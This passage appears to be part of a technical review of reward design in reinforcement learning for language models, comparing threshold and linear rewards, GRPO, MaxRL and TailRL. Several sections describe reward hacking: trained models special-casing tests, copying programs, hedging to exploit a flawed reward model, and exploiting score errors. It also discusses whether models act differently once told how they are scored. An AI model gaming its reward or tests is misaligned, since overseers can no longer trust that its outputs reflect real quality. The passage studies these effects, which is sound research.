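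Normal distributions make the comparison concrete. Suppose that in the starting policy, the outcome m and readability z each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.5. The average readability of programs with outcome m is then −0.5m. With a threshold at 1, about 16% of the programs pass. Their average outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[m\mid m\ge 1]=\frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)}\approx 1.53$$

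where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area to the left. Their average readability is half of that with the sign reversed, −0.76. However strong the reward, it cannot lower readability by more than 0.76.

A linear reward of strength η moves the average outcome from 0 to η and average readability from 0 to −0.5η. When the average outcome has risen by 1.53, readability has fallen by 0.76, the same drop as at the threshold reward's limit. A stronger linear reward moves both averages past that limit, and when the average outcome reaches 3, readability has fallen by 1.5.

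Readability falls by the same amount per unit of improvement under both rewards because both depend only on m. Neither changes how readable the programs with a given m are, so average readability is always −0.5 times the average outcome. In this case, the shape of the reward determines where the loss of readability stops but not its rate.

Someone comparing the two rewards could still find a difference, depending on what they hold equal:

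| What is equal | Mean outcome, threshold | Mean outcome, linear | Fall in readability, threshold | Fall in readability, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| KL distance from the starting policy | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| η, with the same initial spread of rewards | 1.51 | 2.29 | 0.75 | 1.14 |

The first two rows use the threshold reward's limit, where every program passes and the KL distance is −ln 0.159, or about 1.84. The last row uses the η at which 99% of programs pass the threshold. The linear reward looks worse in the second and third rows because it raises the outcome further.

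If readability drops sharply at extreme outcomes, the shape of the reward does affect how much readability is lost for a given improvement in outcome. Suppose programs with an outcome above 2 achieve it by special-casing the tests, which lowers their readability by another 2 units. When the average outcome is 1.53, about 32% of programs are above 2 under the linear reward, but only 14% are under the threshold reward. Average readability falls by 1.35 under the linear reward and by 1.00 under the threshold reward.

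The threshold reward does worse if the shortcuts produce outcomes that barely pass. At the same average outcome, 58% of programs fall between 1 and 1.5 under the threshold reward, compared with 19% under the linear one. A designer could check for either pattern before training by sampling programs from the starting model and plotting readability against the number of tests passed. The plot would not show shortcuts that the model discovers only later.

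### What happens when training compares answers in groups

GRPO adds a complication, because it divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this does to a pass-or-fail reward. If k of the G answers to a question are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G−k)). Leaving aside clipping and the KL term, the update for that question is exactly

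$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}\big)$$

Here s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions that make the correct and the wrong answers more likely. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups it approaches √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. It is zero when every answer passes or every answer fails. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives the same curve by summing the sizes of all the advantages in a group.

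Models learn even less from hard questions when groups are small, because all the answers in a group are often wrong. At a pass rate of 5%, there is a 66% chance that all the answers in a group of eight are wrong. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. They also find that getting 95% of the large-group signal takes a group of 11 for a question with a 50% pass rate, and a group of 69 for a question with a 5% pass rate.

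The questions a model answers correctly about half the time have the most influence on an unrewarded trait such as readability. If the passing programs on those questions are less readable than the failing ones, readability falls, even if the opposite is true on easier questions.

Dividing by the spread reduces this imbalance. Without the division, the factor is p(1−p), so a question with a 10% pass rate gets 36% of the weight of one with a 50% pass rate. Dividing raises this to 60%. Bay and Yearick report that on Big-Math, it raises the share of weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

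Under this procedure, four programs with graded rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 get the same advantages as four that score 0, 0, 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher. Training then pushes answers that score 0.90 and 0.91 apart as hard as answers that score 0 and 1.

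*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes how this can destabilise training. The researchers trained language models to make recommendations, and one of their rewards was the share of respondents who had named a recommended item. If only one answer in a group matched an item, and only one respondent out of 40 had named it, that answer got the same advantage as if all 40 had. One training run diverged, and its KL distance from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. The researchers describe the problem as a worst case, and another model trained normally once they also controlled the length of its answers. For pass-or-fail rewards in groups of eight, they show that the scaling factor varies by a factor of at most about 1.5 between groups that contain both passes and failures.

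Group normalisation makes linear and threshold rewards differ more late in training. Once all of a model's programs pass between 90% and 91% of their tests, a threshold at 80% produces no update, but a linear reward still produces a full-sized one, even if the remaining difference comes from a flaky test. Any trait that happens to correlate with the extra percentage point then changes as quickly as it did when the programs were much worse.

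### A linear reward as an average of thresholds

A program that passes 60% of its tests clears every threshold below 60% and none above it. Its linear reward of 0.6 is therefore the average of all the rewards it would earn under thresholds from 0 to 1. The same is true of the expected reward of a whole policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[m]=\int_0^1 P(m>\tau)\,d\tau$$

The earlier gamble between 0.2 and 0.9 always clears a threshold below 0.2, clears one between those values half the time, and never clears a higher one. If we plot the probability of clearing a threshold against the threshold, the area under the curve is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, the gamble's average outcome.

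Other reward shapes give the thresholds different weights. A smooth reward R(m) weights each threshold by the slope of R at that point, so a reward capped at 0.7 gives no weight to thresholds above 0.7, and a single-threshold reward puts all the weight on that threshold. Covariances average in the same way, so the rate at which a linear reward changes readability is the average of the rates under all the separate thresholds. In that average, a strong effect at some levels of the outcome can be offset by an opposite effect at others.

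*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, a training method for pass-or-fail rewards. Ordinary training maximises the average pass rate p across questions, while MaxRL maximises the average of log p. This multiplies the gradient of each question's pass rate by 1/p, so raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

The logarithm also has an interpretation in terms of repeated attempts. Write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Since log p equals −Σ(1−p)^k/k, the MaxRL gradient is

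$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. With N samples per question, MaxRL can estimate only about the first N terms, so drawing more samples changes what it optimises. MaxRL requires only a small change to the algorithm, which is to divide each reward's distance from the group mean by that mean rather than by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, the correct answer gets an advantage of 3 and each incorrect answer gets −1.

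GRPO's weight in these terms is 1/√(p(1−p)). This weight multiplies the gradient of p, which already contains a factor of p(1−p), so the product is the √(p(1−p)) of Bay and Yearick. For any single question, ordinary training, GRPO and MaxRL all favour passing answers over failing ones. They differ in how much weight they give each question, so the limit on how far a trait can move on one question, z_pass, is the same for all three.

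Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to graded rewards. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average logarithm of the pass probability over all thresholds:

$$J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1 \log P(R>\tau)\,d\tau$$

Each threshold now has a weight of 1/P(R>τ), so a level that 1% of responses exceed counts 100 times as much as it would under the expected reward. In practice, the algorithm divides one unit of credit for each threshold equally among the sampled responses that exceed it. Suppose four programs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. All four share the credit up to 0.2, three share it from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best program gets all of it from 0.5 to 0.8, so their credits are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.45. After subtracting the mean, the two middle programs have an advantage of −0.05, so training makes them less likely. Under the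 expected reward, their advantage would be zero.

This emphasis helps when good responses are rare. In a text-based maze, the researchers gave models partial credit for getting close to the exit and full credit for the shortest path. TailRL learned from starting models that found the shortest path only 0.01% of the time, while methods that maximise the expected reward did not learn reliably from such weak models. MaxRL and TailRL still cannot learn from a reward level that no sample reaches, so they only reduce the problem of a distant threshold.

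The same emphasis on top-scoring responses could increase the neglect of unrewarded traits. By the covariance argument, the rate at which TailRL changes a trait depends on how responses above each threshold differ from the average response, however rare those responses are. Readability therefore starts to fall much sooner than it would when training on the expected reward if the few top-scoring programs are unreadable, and rises sooner if they are unusually well written. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that weighting the thresholds unevenly is equivalent to applying TailRL to a reward of a different shape, so a designer could reduce the emphasis on the top by reshaping the reward.

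### Why outputs become less varied

When the reward depends on one answer at a time, variety is unrewarded. A model that always gives the same correct proof earns as much as one that varies among ten. Dymetman traces the resulting loss of variety to the flat maximum of a pass-or-fail reward. Infinitely many policies always pass and so earn the maximum, and the reward doesn't favour any of them over the others.

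In theory, a KL penalty breaks the tie between policies that always pass, because the best policy under the penalty keeps the passing responses in their original proportions. But a network may be unable to represent that policy. It would have to coordinate its token choices so that many different responses all pass, whereas it can produce the same passing response every time just by memorising it. If the penalty is very weak, even a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

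Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences, and the starting model passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy can base each symbol only on the one before, so it cannot check the last symbol against the first, but it can pass by repeating the same symbol.

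With η = 5, the best policy found gives 97% of its probability to the sequences 000, 111 and 222. With η = 10, it gives 97% to 000 alone. The starting policy restricted to passing sequences would give about 49% to the six passing sequences that this policy rarely produces. Another policy under the same restriction is much closer to that distribution, but it passes only about 39% of the time.

Training can lose variety even when the model is able to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman tested such a version, and gradient ascent still collapsed when the reward was strong, because it reached a narrow policy first. Starting from a solution found with a moderate reward reduced the collapse. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, "not a formal guarantee", and a model with 27 possible outputs cannot show how strong the effect is in a large network.

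Experiments with language models show a similar narrowing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a 360-million-parameter model on a fixed set of school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes through the data. Under GRPO, single attempts succeeded more often, but the model solved fewer problems when it had many attempts, with pass@k falling sharply for larger k. Under MaxRL, which used the same pass-or-fail reward, pass@k fell much less. With larger models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL raised pass@k above both the starting model and the GRPO-trained model in 7 of 8 tests. Since the reward had the same shape throughout, these differences come from how the algorithm weights the questions.

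Graded rewards can narrow a model's outputs too. If one response scores higher than all the others and there is no penalty, the best policy gives only that response. In another experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow C++ programs to make them faster. An incorrect rewrite earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed-up factor, so an exact copy of the original earned 1. At first, 74.4% of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

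The model trained with GRPO learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs were correct, and its average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL kept producing riskier rewrites and made more mistakes, but its average reward reached 2.92. When the researchers took the best of 1,024 attempts at each problem, the average speed-up was 7.7 times with TailRL and 0.98 times with GRPO. Copying was therefore far from the best policy, even for maximising the average reward. Training reinforced it because it was common and reliable among the early samples, when most attempts at something better failed.

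Narrowing also weakens the earlier limit on neglect. Under a pass-or-fail reward, readability stops at its average among passing programs only if training keeps those programs in their original proportions. If the model settles on a single passing program, readability depends on that program alone and could be better than the average or much worse. Two training runs with the same reward could therefore produce code that differs in readability.

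### Training that misses the best policy

A cap on the reward limits how much an exploit can earn, but it doesn't ensure that agents learn a better strategy. In Metoyer's experiment, agents with a button that relieved their three internal needs learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, although solving it earned more than pressing the button. In a second task, agents had to fetch a ball from a locked room. They learned to do this in none of the 20 runs with the button and in all 20 runs without it.

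The cap comes from the way the bonus works. Each need is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's *drive* D is the sum of their squares. The three needs start at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. Each step earns the fall in D, or loses the rise:

$$r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}$$

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the bicycle with potentials. The total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so it cannot exceed 0.75, even with discounting. With the button available, the best solution Metoyer found for the first task earned at least 1.462 on every layout checked.

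The trained agents earned about 0.7. They collected 93% to 96% of the possible bonus and almost nothing from the task. Their choices were nearly random. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they chose among the seven actions, was 1.84 to 1.94 out of a maximum of 1.95. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

Depending on the settings, the trained agents pressed the button on between 6% and 27% of their steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random, so they were not simply pressing it constantly. Metoyer cautiously concludes that training failed to teach the task, left the policy diffuse, and adjusted the rate of pressing to how fast the needs grew.

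Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. Random behaviour with a free button already earns most of the cap, so what an agent can still learn from the bonus is mostly when to press. The training algorithm also rescaled the advantages in each batch, so the frequent small rewards from the button may have outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the runs reached the goal at least once, and half first did so within about 27,000 of their 2 million steps. But of the 77 that reached the goal and ended up failing, only 7 had partly learned the task before their performance declined.

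A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning of the task, but with a penalty of 0.01, agents learned it in only 3 of 20 runs. In a simplified grid, the best policy never pressed the button once the penalty reached about 0.011. The button was worth only 0.012 more than the best route without it, so its effect on training was disproportionate to its value.

The same bonus sometimes reinforced behaviour that made the reward worse. In some runs without the button, where the needs grew faster, agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key. This relieved one need while the other two grew, and the bonus totalled between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. At one growth rate, 27 of 60 agents did this when the algorithm rescaled advantages, compared with none of 60 when it did not. Without rescaling, however, agents trained on the task reward alone never learned the task.

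These experiments cover two small grid tasks and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer did not vary the strength of the incentive to explore, which could matter a lot for agents whose behaviour stays close to random. The comparison with the best solution also assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, which it can't. The results are still a clear counterexample to the idea that capping a reward is enough to make it safe to train on.

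### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The training algorithm adjusts the model to increase the expected reward, but the trained model may not have reward as its goal. Researchers disagree about how closely the training objective and the model's goals are connected. One side sums up its position with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target".

On this view, reward shapes a model much as selective breeding shapes a dog. The reward appears in the policy gradient only as a number that scales the update. The model usually doesn't receive it as an input, and a response becomes more likely because it scored well, whether or not the model predicted that it would. Likewise, in the covariance calculation, readability falls because unreadable programs scored higher, even if the model has no information about the scoring.

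Critics argue that this account fits only some learning methods. PPO and similar *model-free* algorithms reinforce actions directly. A *model-based* agent predicts what each action will lead to, estimates how much reward will follow, and picks the action with the highest estimate, so it chooses actions because of the reward it expects. Critics expect the most capable future systems to plan this way. If they do, researchers could learn little about them from observing today's model-free training. Defenders of the account have accepted part of this argument and limited their claim to model-free policy gradient methods.

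Both sides cite human behaviour as evidence. People plan carefully for important decisions, yet they die for their children, and many say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give them a simulated life of perfect experiences. People may value the things that once brought them reward, rather than reward itself. Or they may pursue reward but predict it badly. On this second reading, the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs the promised pleasures, and a more rational planner would enter the machine. The examples fit both readings, so they cannot settle the question.

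The experiments above support the first view for the systems they cover. Metoyer's agents collected less than half of the available reward, and the model trained to speed up programs copied them instead. But an agent that wanted reward and was bad at getting it might behave similarly, and results from small networks are weak evidence about models that can read a description of their own training.

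The difference matters for unrewarded behaviour in situations that training did not cover. A model that acts from habits shaped by training should keep writing comments wherever the reward never selected against them. A model that pursues reward would stop once it worked out that comments earn no reward and have some downside, even if it had never tried leaving them out. It would also respond to a new threshold on the first attempt, as an employee can.

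One way to tell the two apart is to change what a model believes about its scoring without training it further. Suppose it normally writes readable code, and we then state in its prompt that only an automatic test will score the code. If readability drops at once, the model is taking the expected score into account. That could still be a learned habit of following the stated criteria, so the experiment would be more convincing if the model had to infer from indirect clues how its code would be scored.

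## Experiments that compare reward shapes

In theory, a threshold can protect an unrewarded behaviour or damage it, depending on where the threshold lies and how the responses above it differ from those below. Several research groups have compared reward schedules using the same model and task. The coarser reward produced a better model in some experiments and a worse one in others. Most of the researchers measured only what the reward was meant to improve, so these experiments provide limited evidence on neglect.

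### Drawing boxes around objects

The clearest case of neglect comes from computer vision. In one test of TailRL, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained an image network to draw a box around an object in a photograph. They scored each box by its *overlap* with the correct one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is too far left by a third of its width has an overlap of 0.5. A shift of a seventh of its width gives 0.75, and a shift of a nineteenth gives 0.9.

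One network received the overlap itself as its reward, so its reward was linear. Two others received 1 if the overlap exceeded a threshold and 0 if it did not, with the threshold at 0.5 for one and 0.75 for the other. These two trained with MaxRL, which is what TailRL becomes when the reward is pass-or-fail, and all other settings stayed the same. The researchers then checked how often each network's top choice of box met three standards. The shares are approximate:

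| Reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Threshold at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The networks trained with a threshold reward neglected precision beyond the threshold, which was valued but unrewarded. Under the linear reward, half of the boxes with an overlap above 0.5 also exceeded 0.9, compared with only about one in 40 under the 0.5 threshold.

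Precision involved no trade-off here, because a tight box takes no more effort than a loose one. The network stopped improving at the threshold because an overlap of 0.95 earned the same reward as one of 0.55. On the stricter tests, drawing more samples per image kept helping the linear network but not the threshold networks.

The network with the 0.75 threshold matched the linear one on the two easier tests, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 did no harm there. But in the coding example, a higher threshold took effort away from readability. Raising the threshold is harmless only if it doesn't require sacrificing another quality and some early samples already reach the new threshold.

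The choice of algorithm mattered too. With the same linear reward, GRPO with 1,024 samples per image did worse at an overlap of 0.5 than TailRL with 16. GRPO with a linear reward therefore seems to have done worse on the easiest test than MaxRL with a threshold reward.

### Partial credit for code

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared a linear reward, equal to the share of unit tests a program passes, with a threshold reward given only for passing all of them. The linear reward should help on hard problems, where none of the sampled programs passes every test and the threshold reward gives the model no signal to learn from.

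They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 programs per problem, 768 updates and no KL penalty. They mostly used GRPO, but repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, a method that subtracts the average reward of the other samples without dividing by the spread. The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems that each model solved in one attempt and in 16:

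| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all tests | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all tests | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards did about equally well, except on Qwen3-4B, where the threshold reward did better. With 16 attempts, the threshold reward led in all four pairs by a small margin of seven to nine problems.

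Neither reward gives credit for variety, which the last two columns measure indirectly. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, going from one attempt to 16 added 17.0 points under the threshold reward and 14.7 under the linear reward (partial credit). Two of the other three pairs show a similar difference, and Qwen3-4B shows almost none. The linear reward therefore preserved no more variety than the threshold reward, and perhaps a little less.

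Partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO, but by the end, the DeepSeek models trained on the two rewards had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems. Both models solved 2,650 problems, and neither solved 774. This fits the earlier result that both rewards lead to the same policy in the limit if the starting model sometimes passes every test.

Two refinements made little difference. Giving more weight to harder tests produced 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Starting with partial credit and switching to the threshold reward after 256 updates produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the threshold reward throughout.

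Li and colleagues then looked for the reason and found that the problem was the direction of the updates. Partial credit did provide plenty of distinct rewards. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 47% of programs earned something between 0 and 1. The researchers then took 392 problems on which all 16 programs had failed but a stronger model had found a full solution. When they applied one small GRPO update based on partial credit, the likelihood of the full solution barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group, the same kind of update raised that likelihood much more clearly.

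They also used DeepSeek-R1 to sort the failed programs into near misses, which needed only a small fix, and dead ends, such as programs that used the wrong algorithm, were too slow or relied on tricks that fit the tests. The samples included both kinds for 318 of the problems, and in 116 of those the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In one problem, the task was to compute the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12,345. A program that divided enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program much closer to the right method passed fewer because of a bug.

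On 225 of the 392 problems, partial credit made at least one dead end more likely and at least one near miss less likely. The reward could therefore penalise a sound method, even though that quality was valued. But the labels came from another language model, and Li and colleagues applied them only to failed programs from early in training. For the final programs, they report only correctness, and did not measure readability or any other quality outside the tests.

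The comparison with RLOO changes the reward's strength as well as its shape. A program that passes 90% of its tests scores 0.1 less than a perfect program under partial credit, and 1 less under the threshold reward. GRPO removes part of this difference by rescaling the rewards in each group, but RLOO does not.

### A small test in mathematics

In Sahoo's comparison of a "hard" (pass-or-fail) reward with a "continuous" one, the hard reward also did better. After 200 training steps, Qwen3-4B solved 40 of 100 school mathematics problems with the hard reward and 28 with the continuous one. It solved 33 with each of two hybrid schedules, one that moved gradually from the hard reward to the continuous one and one that did the reverse.

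This evidence would be weak even without the extra terms in the continuous reward. Each schedule was run only once, and each step used four answers to a single problem. A gap of 12 on 100 test problems is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

The study did measure *perplexity*, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Only the continuous reward depended on perplexity, favouring low values, yet perplexity ended at 2.18 under the hard reward and 2.28 under the continuous one. A difference this small in single runs means little, but it gives no sign that the hard reward led the model to neglect fluency.

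The hard reward has its own threshold effect. It adds a small bonus for the required format but caps the total at 1, which a correct answer already receives, so the bonus raises the reward only when the answer is wrong.

### Bending a reward model's score

When a reward model supplies the score, training can raise the score past the point where it still reflects quality. Fu and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, released in 2022, as evidence of this *over-optimisation*. In those synthetic experiments, a "gold" reward stood in for true quality, and optimising an imperfect proxy further could make the gold reward fall.

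One remedy is to bend the score before training on it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed the reward

$$R=\log\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(0.85)}\big)$$

where the subtracted term is the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the scores of reference responses. The curve is almost straight well below this level and almost flat well above it. Going from four points below to three points below adds about 0.97, while going from four above to five above adds about 0.01. Training therefore gains far more from repairing poor responses than from polishing good ones.

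Fu and colleagues compared this transformation with others by training Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, with PPO on a collection of general prompts. After one pass through the data, a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results against the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and adjust for length:

| Reward during training | Win rate (%) | Average length |
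|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. In a similar run on other data, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a Las Vegas trip, and the model described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but did not compare the prices.

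Most of the improvement over the raw score did not require a curved reward such as the sigmoid. Standardising and rescaling are both linear at any given moment, but standardising had a win rate of 0.03% and rescaling had one of 67%. The two rewards differ in strength, because standardised scores have a spread of about 1, whereas rescaled scores all fit between 0 and 1 and so have a much smaller spread. The rescaled reward therefore counts for less against the KL penalty and is easier for PPO's critic to predict.

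Fu and colleagues' own experiments with strength are consistent with this. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. A ceiling changes the reward's strength as well as its shape, because it reduces the largest rewards that the critic has to predict.

The reward's shape may matter more in longer training. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with the rescaled reward but held steady with the sigmoid.

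The clipped reward also has limits, but it failed as badly as the raw score. A likely reason is that its limits follow the running mean, so the upper limit rises whenever the model's scores rise.

Fu and colleagues also tested a sigmoid that rises late:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3(x-3)}}$$

where x is the number of points by which the response beats the reference. This is close to a threshold at 3. It pays about 0.0001 for a response as good as the reference, 0.05 at 2 points, 0.5 at 3 and 0.95 at 4. The model improved slowly at first, and reward hacking followed later in training.

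Another of their measurements suggests why. They converted the scores into the probability, implied by the reward model, that the trained model's response would be preferred. This probability tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, an advantage of 1.4 points, and less closely above that. The late-rising curve gave almost no reward in the range where the score was reliable, and most of its increase came above that range. A threshold therefore gives no protection if the model can reach it only by exploiting errors in the score.

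The results also depend on the algorithm. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to the critic, which learns poorly from very large rewards. With A2C, which also uses a critic, Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of 0.40 when trained on the raw score and about 0.74 when trained on the sigmoid. The differences were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.68 to 0.52 on the raw score and ended near 0.62 on the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better on the raw score (0.84) than on the sigmoid (0.81).

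GRPO also undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. Their sigmoid rewards lie between 0.982 and 0.999, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages range from −1.64 to 0.91. The raw scores would give only a slightly wider range, from −1.34 to 1.34. The incentive to keep raising the score would disappear only if the rewards were exactly tied.

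These experiments did not isolate an unrewarded behaviour. The judge compared whole responses, so a lower win rate could reflect incoherence, a missed question or some other fault. Brevity comes closest to being such a behaviour. Responses more than doubled in length under the raw score, but Fu and colleagues included a length penalty in their PPO training, so brevity was not entirely unrewarded.

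### Turning near-ties into ties

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, deliberately create exact ties. They argue that reward models are *oversensitive*, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. For example, a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019 has at least two correct answers, Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won neither title, so a wrong answer scored higher than Farah.

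They propose two measures, both of which treat score gaps up to a tolerance ε as ties. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two responses scores higher by more than ε. *Specificity* is the chance that two equally good responses score within ε of each other:

$$D(\varepsilon)=P\big(r_a>r_b+\varepsilon\mid u_a>u_b\big),\qquad S(\varepsilon)=P\big(|r_a-r_b|\le\varepsilon\mid u_a=u_b\big)$$

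Viswanathan and colleagues analyse a reward model in a setting where true quality takes only whole-number values. The score rises by s with each level of quality and includes an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The error can never reverse the order of two levels, so with no tolerance the reward model always ranks a better response above a worse one. But it almost never gives two equally good responses the same score.

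Raising the tolerance ε increases specificity but reduces discriminative ability. With ε measured in units of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where it reaches 5/6. If there are only two levels of quality, a threshold halfway between them makes both measures equal to 1. But if the threshold cuts through the middle of one level, half of the pairs of responses at that level get different rewards.

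The errors in this model are so small that the highest-scoring response is always of the highest quality, though it will also have as much as possible of any trait that the reward model wrongly rewards. The model alone therefore doesn't explain why training on the raw score would make responses worse.

Group normalisation is one possible explanation. Suppose two correct answers score 9 and 6, where the first scores higher only because it uses hedging words such as "possibly", and two wrong answers score 2 and 1. GRPO gives the hedged correct answer an advantage of 1.41 and the plain one 0.47, so it reinforces the hedged answer three times as strongly. When every answer in a group is correct, the scores may differ only because of hedging, and GRPO scales up even small differences until the advantages are as large as in any other group. With a pass mark at 4, both correct answers in the first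 group would have an advantage of 1, and the all-correct group would produce no update.

Since nobody knows in advance where the thresholds should be, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each group of responses. They score every response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units, and use the variation to estimate each score's uncertainty. They then calculate the probability that two scores truly differ by less than a margin Δ, and cluster the responses so that this probability exceeds a minimum for every pair in a cluster. Each response's reward is its cluster's rank, a whole number.

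For Skywork V1, the margin was 10 and the minimum probability was 0.8. If two scores were 5 points apart and each had a standard deviation of 3, the probability would be about 0.88 and the responses could share a cluster. If the scores were 8 points apart, the probability would be about 0.68, which is too low for them to share one. The method lengthened training by about 15%.

On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models tested but lowered discriminative ability. For GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79% while discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. The changes for Skywork V2 were much smaller, from 45% to 50% and from 98% to 96%. A simple threshold at the median score brought specificity to about 60% but erased roughly a third of the real differences, leaving discriminative ability at about 67%, so making a reward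 coarser does not in itself improve it.

### A reward model with a planted flaw

To test whether ties improve training, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known fault. They collected pairs of responses to prompts with precise instructions. In most pairs, only one response followed the instructions, and the label favoured it. In the rest, the two responses were equally correct but one hedged, and the label favoured the one that hedged. These pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

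They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the scores, with three runs per condition. When 20% of pairs favoured hedging, training on the raw score improved instruction-following at first, then worsened it as the model hedged more. When 10% did, instruction-following also declined, but less. Clustering preserved instruction-following in both cases and led to less hedging. For example, after 112 steps, the model trained on the raw score answered a riddle about a place that is easy to enter and hard to leave by inserting "possibly" throughout, while the model trained with clustering answered "a casino" with only a little hedging.

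Clipping the extreme scores worked well with the 10% mixture but very badly with the 20% mixture. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the flaw has more weight, clipping may remove the reward for the task instead of the reward for the flaw.

This experiment measured a trait that designers would want to limit, but the raw score penalised plain wording rather than leaving it unrewarded in the sense used here. Clustering removed much of that penalty, bringing plain wording closer to having no effect on the reward, the condition in which drift can occur.

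In a more realistic test, they trained the same model with GRPO on the scores of four existing reward models. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from instruction-following and mathematics collections and half from ordinary conversations. The four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks (IFEval for instructions, and GSM8K and MATH for mathematics) gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and no different in the other 14.

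One standard deviation across three runs is a lenient threshold, but if the results were due to chance, some would probably have gone in the opposite direction. With two of the reward models, some training runs on clustered rewards still produced models that answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The three benchmarks match only half of the training prompts, so they do not measure whether ordinary conversations got better or worse.

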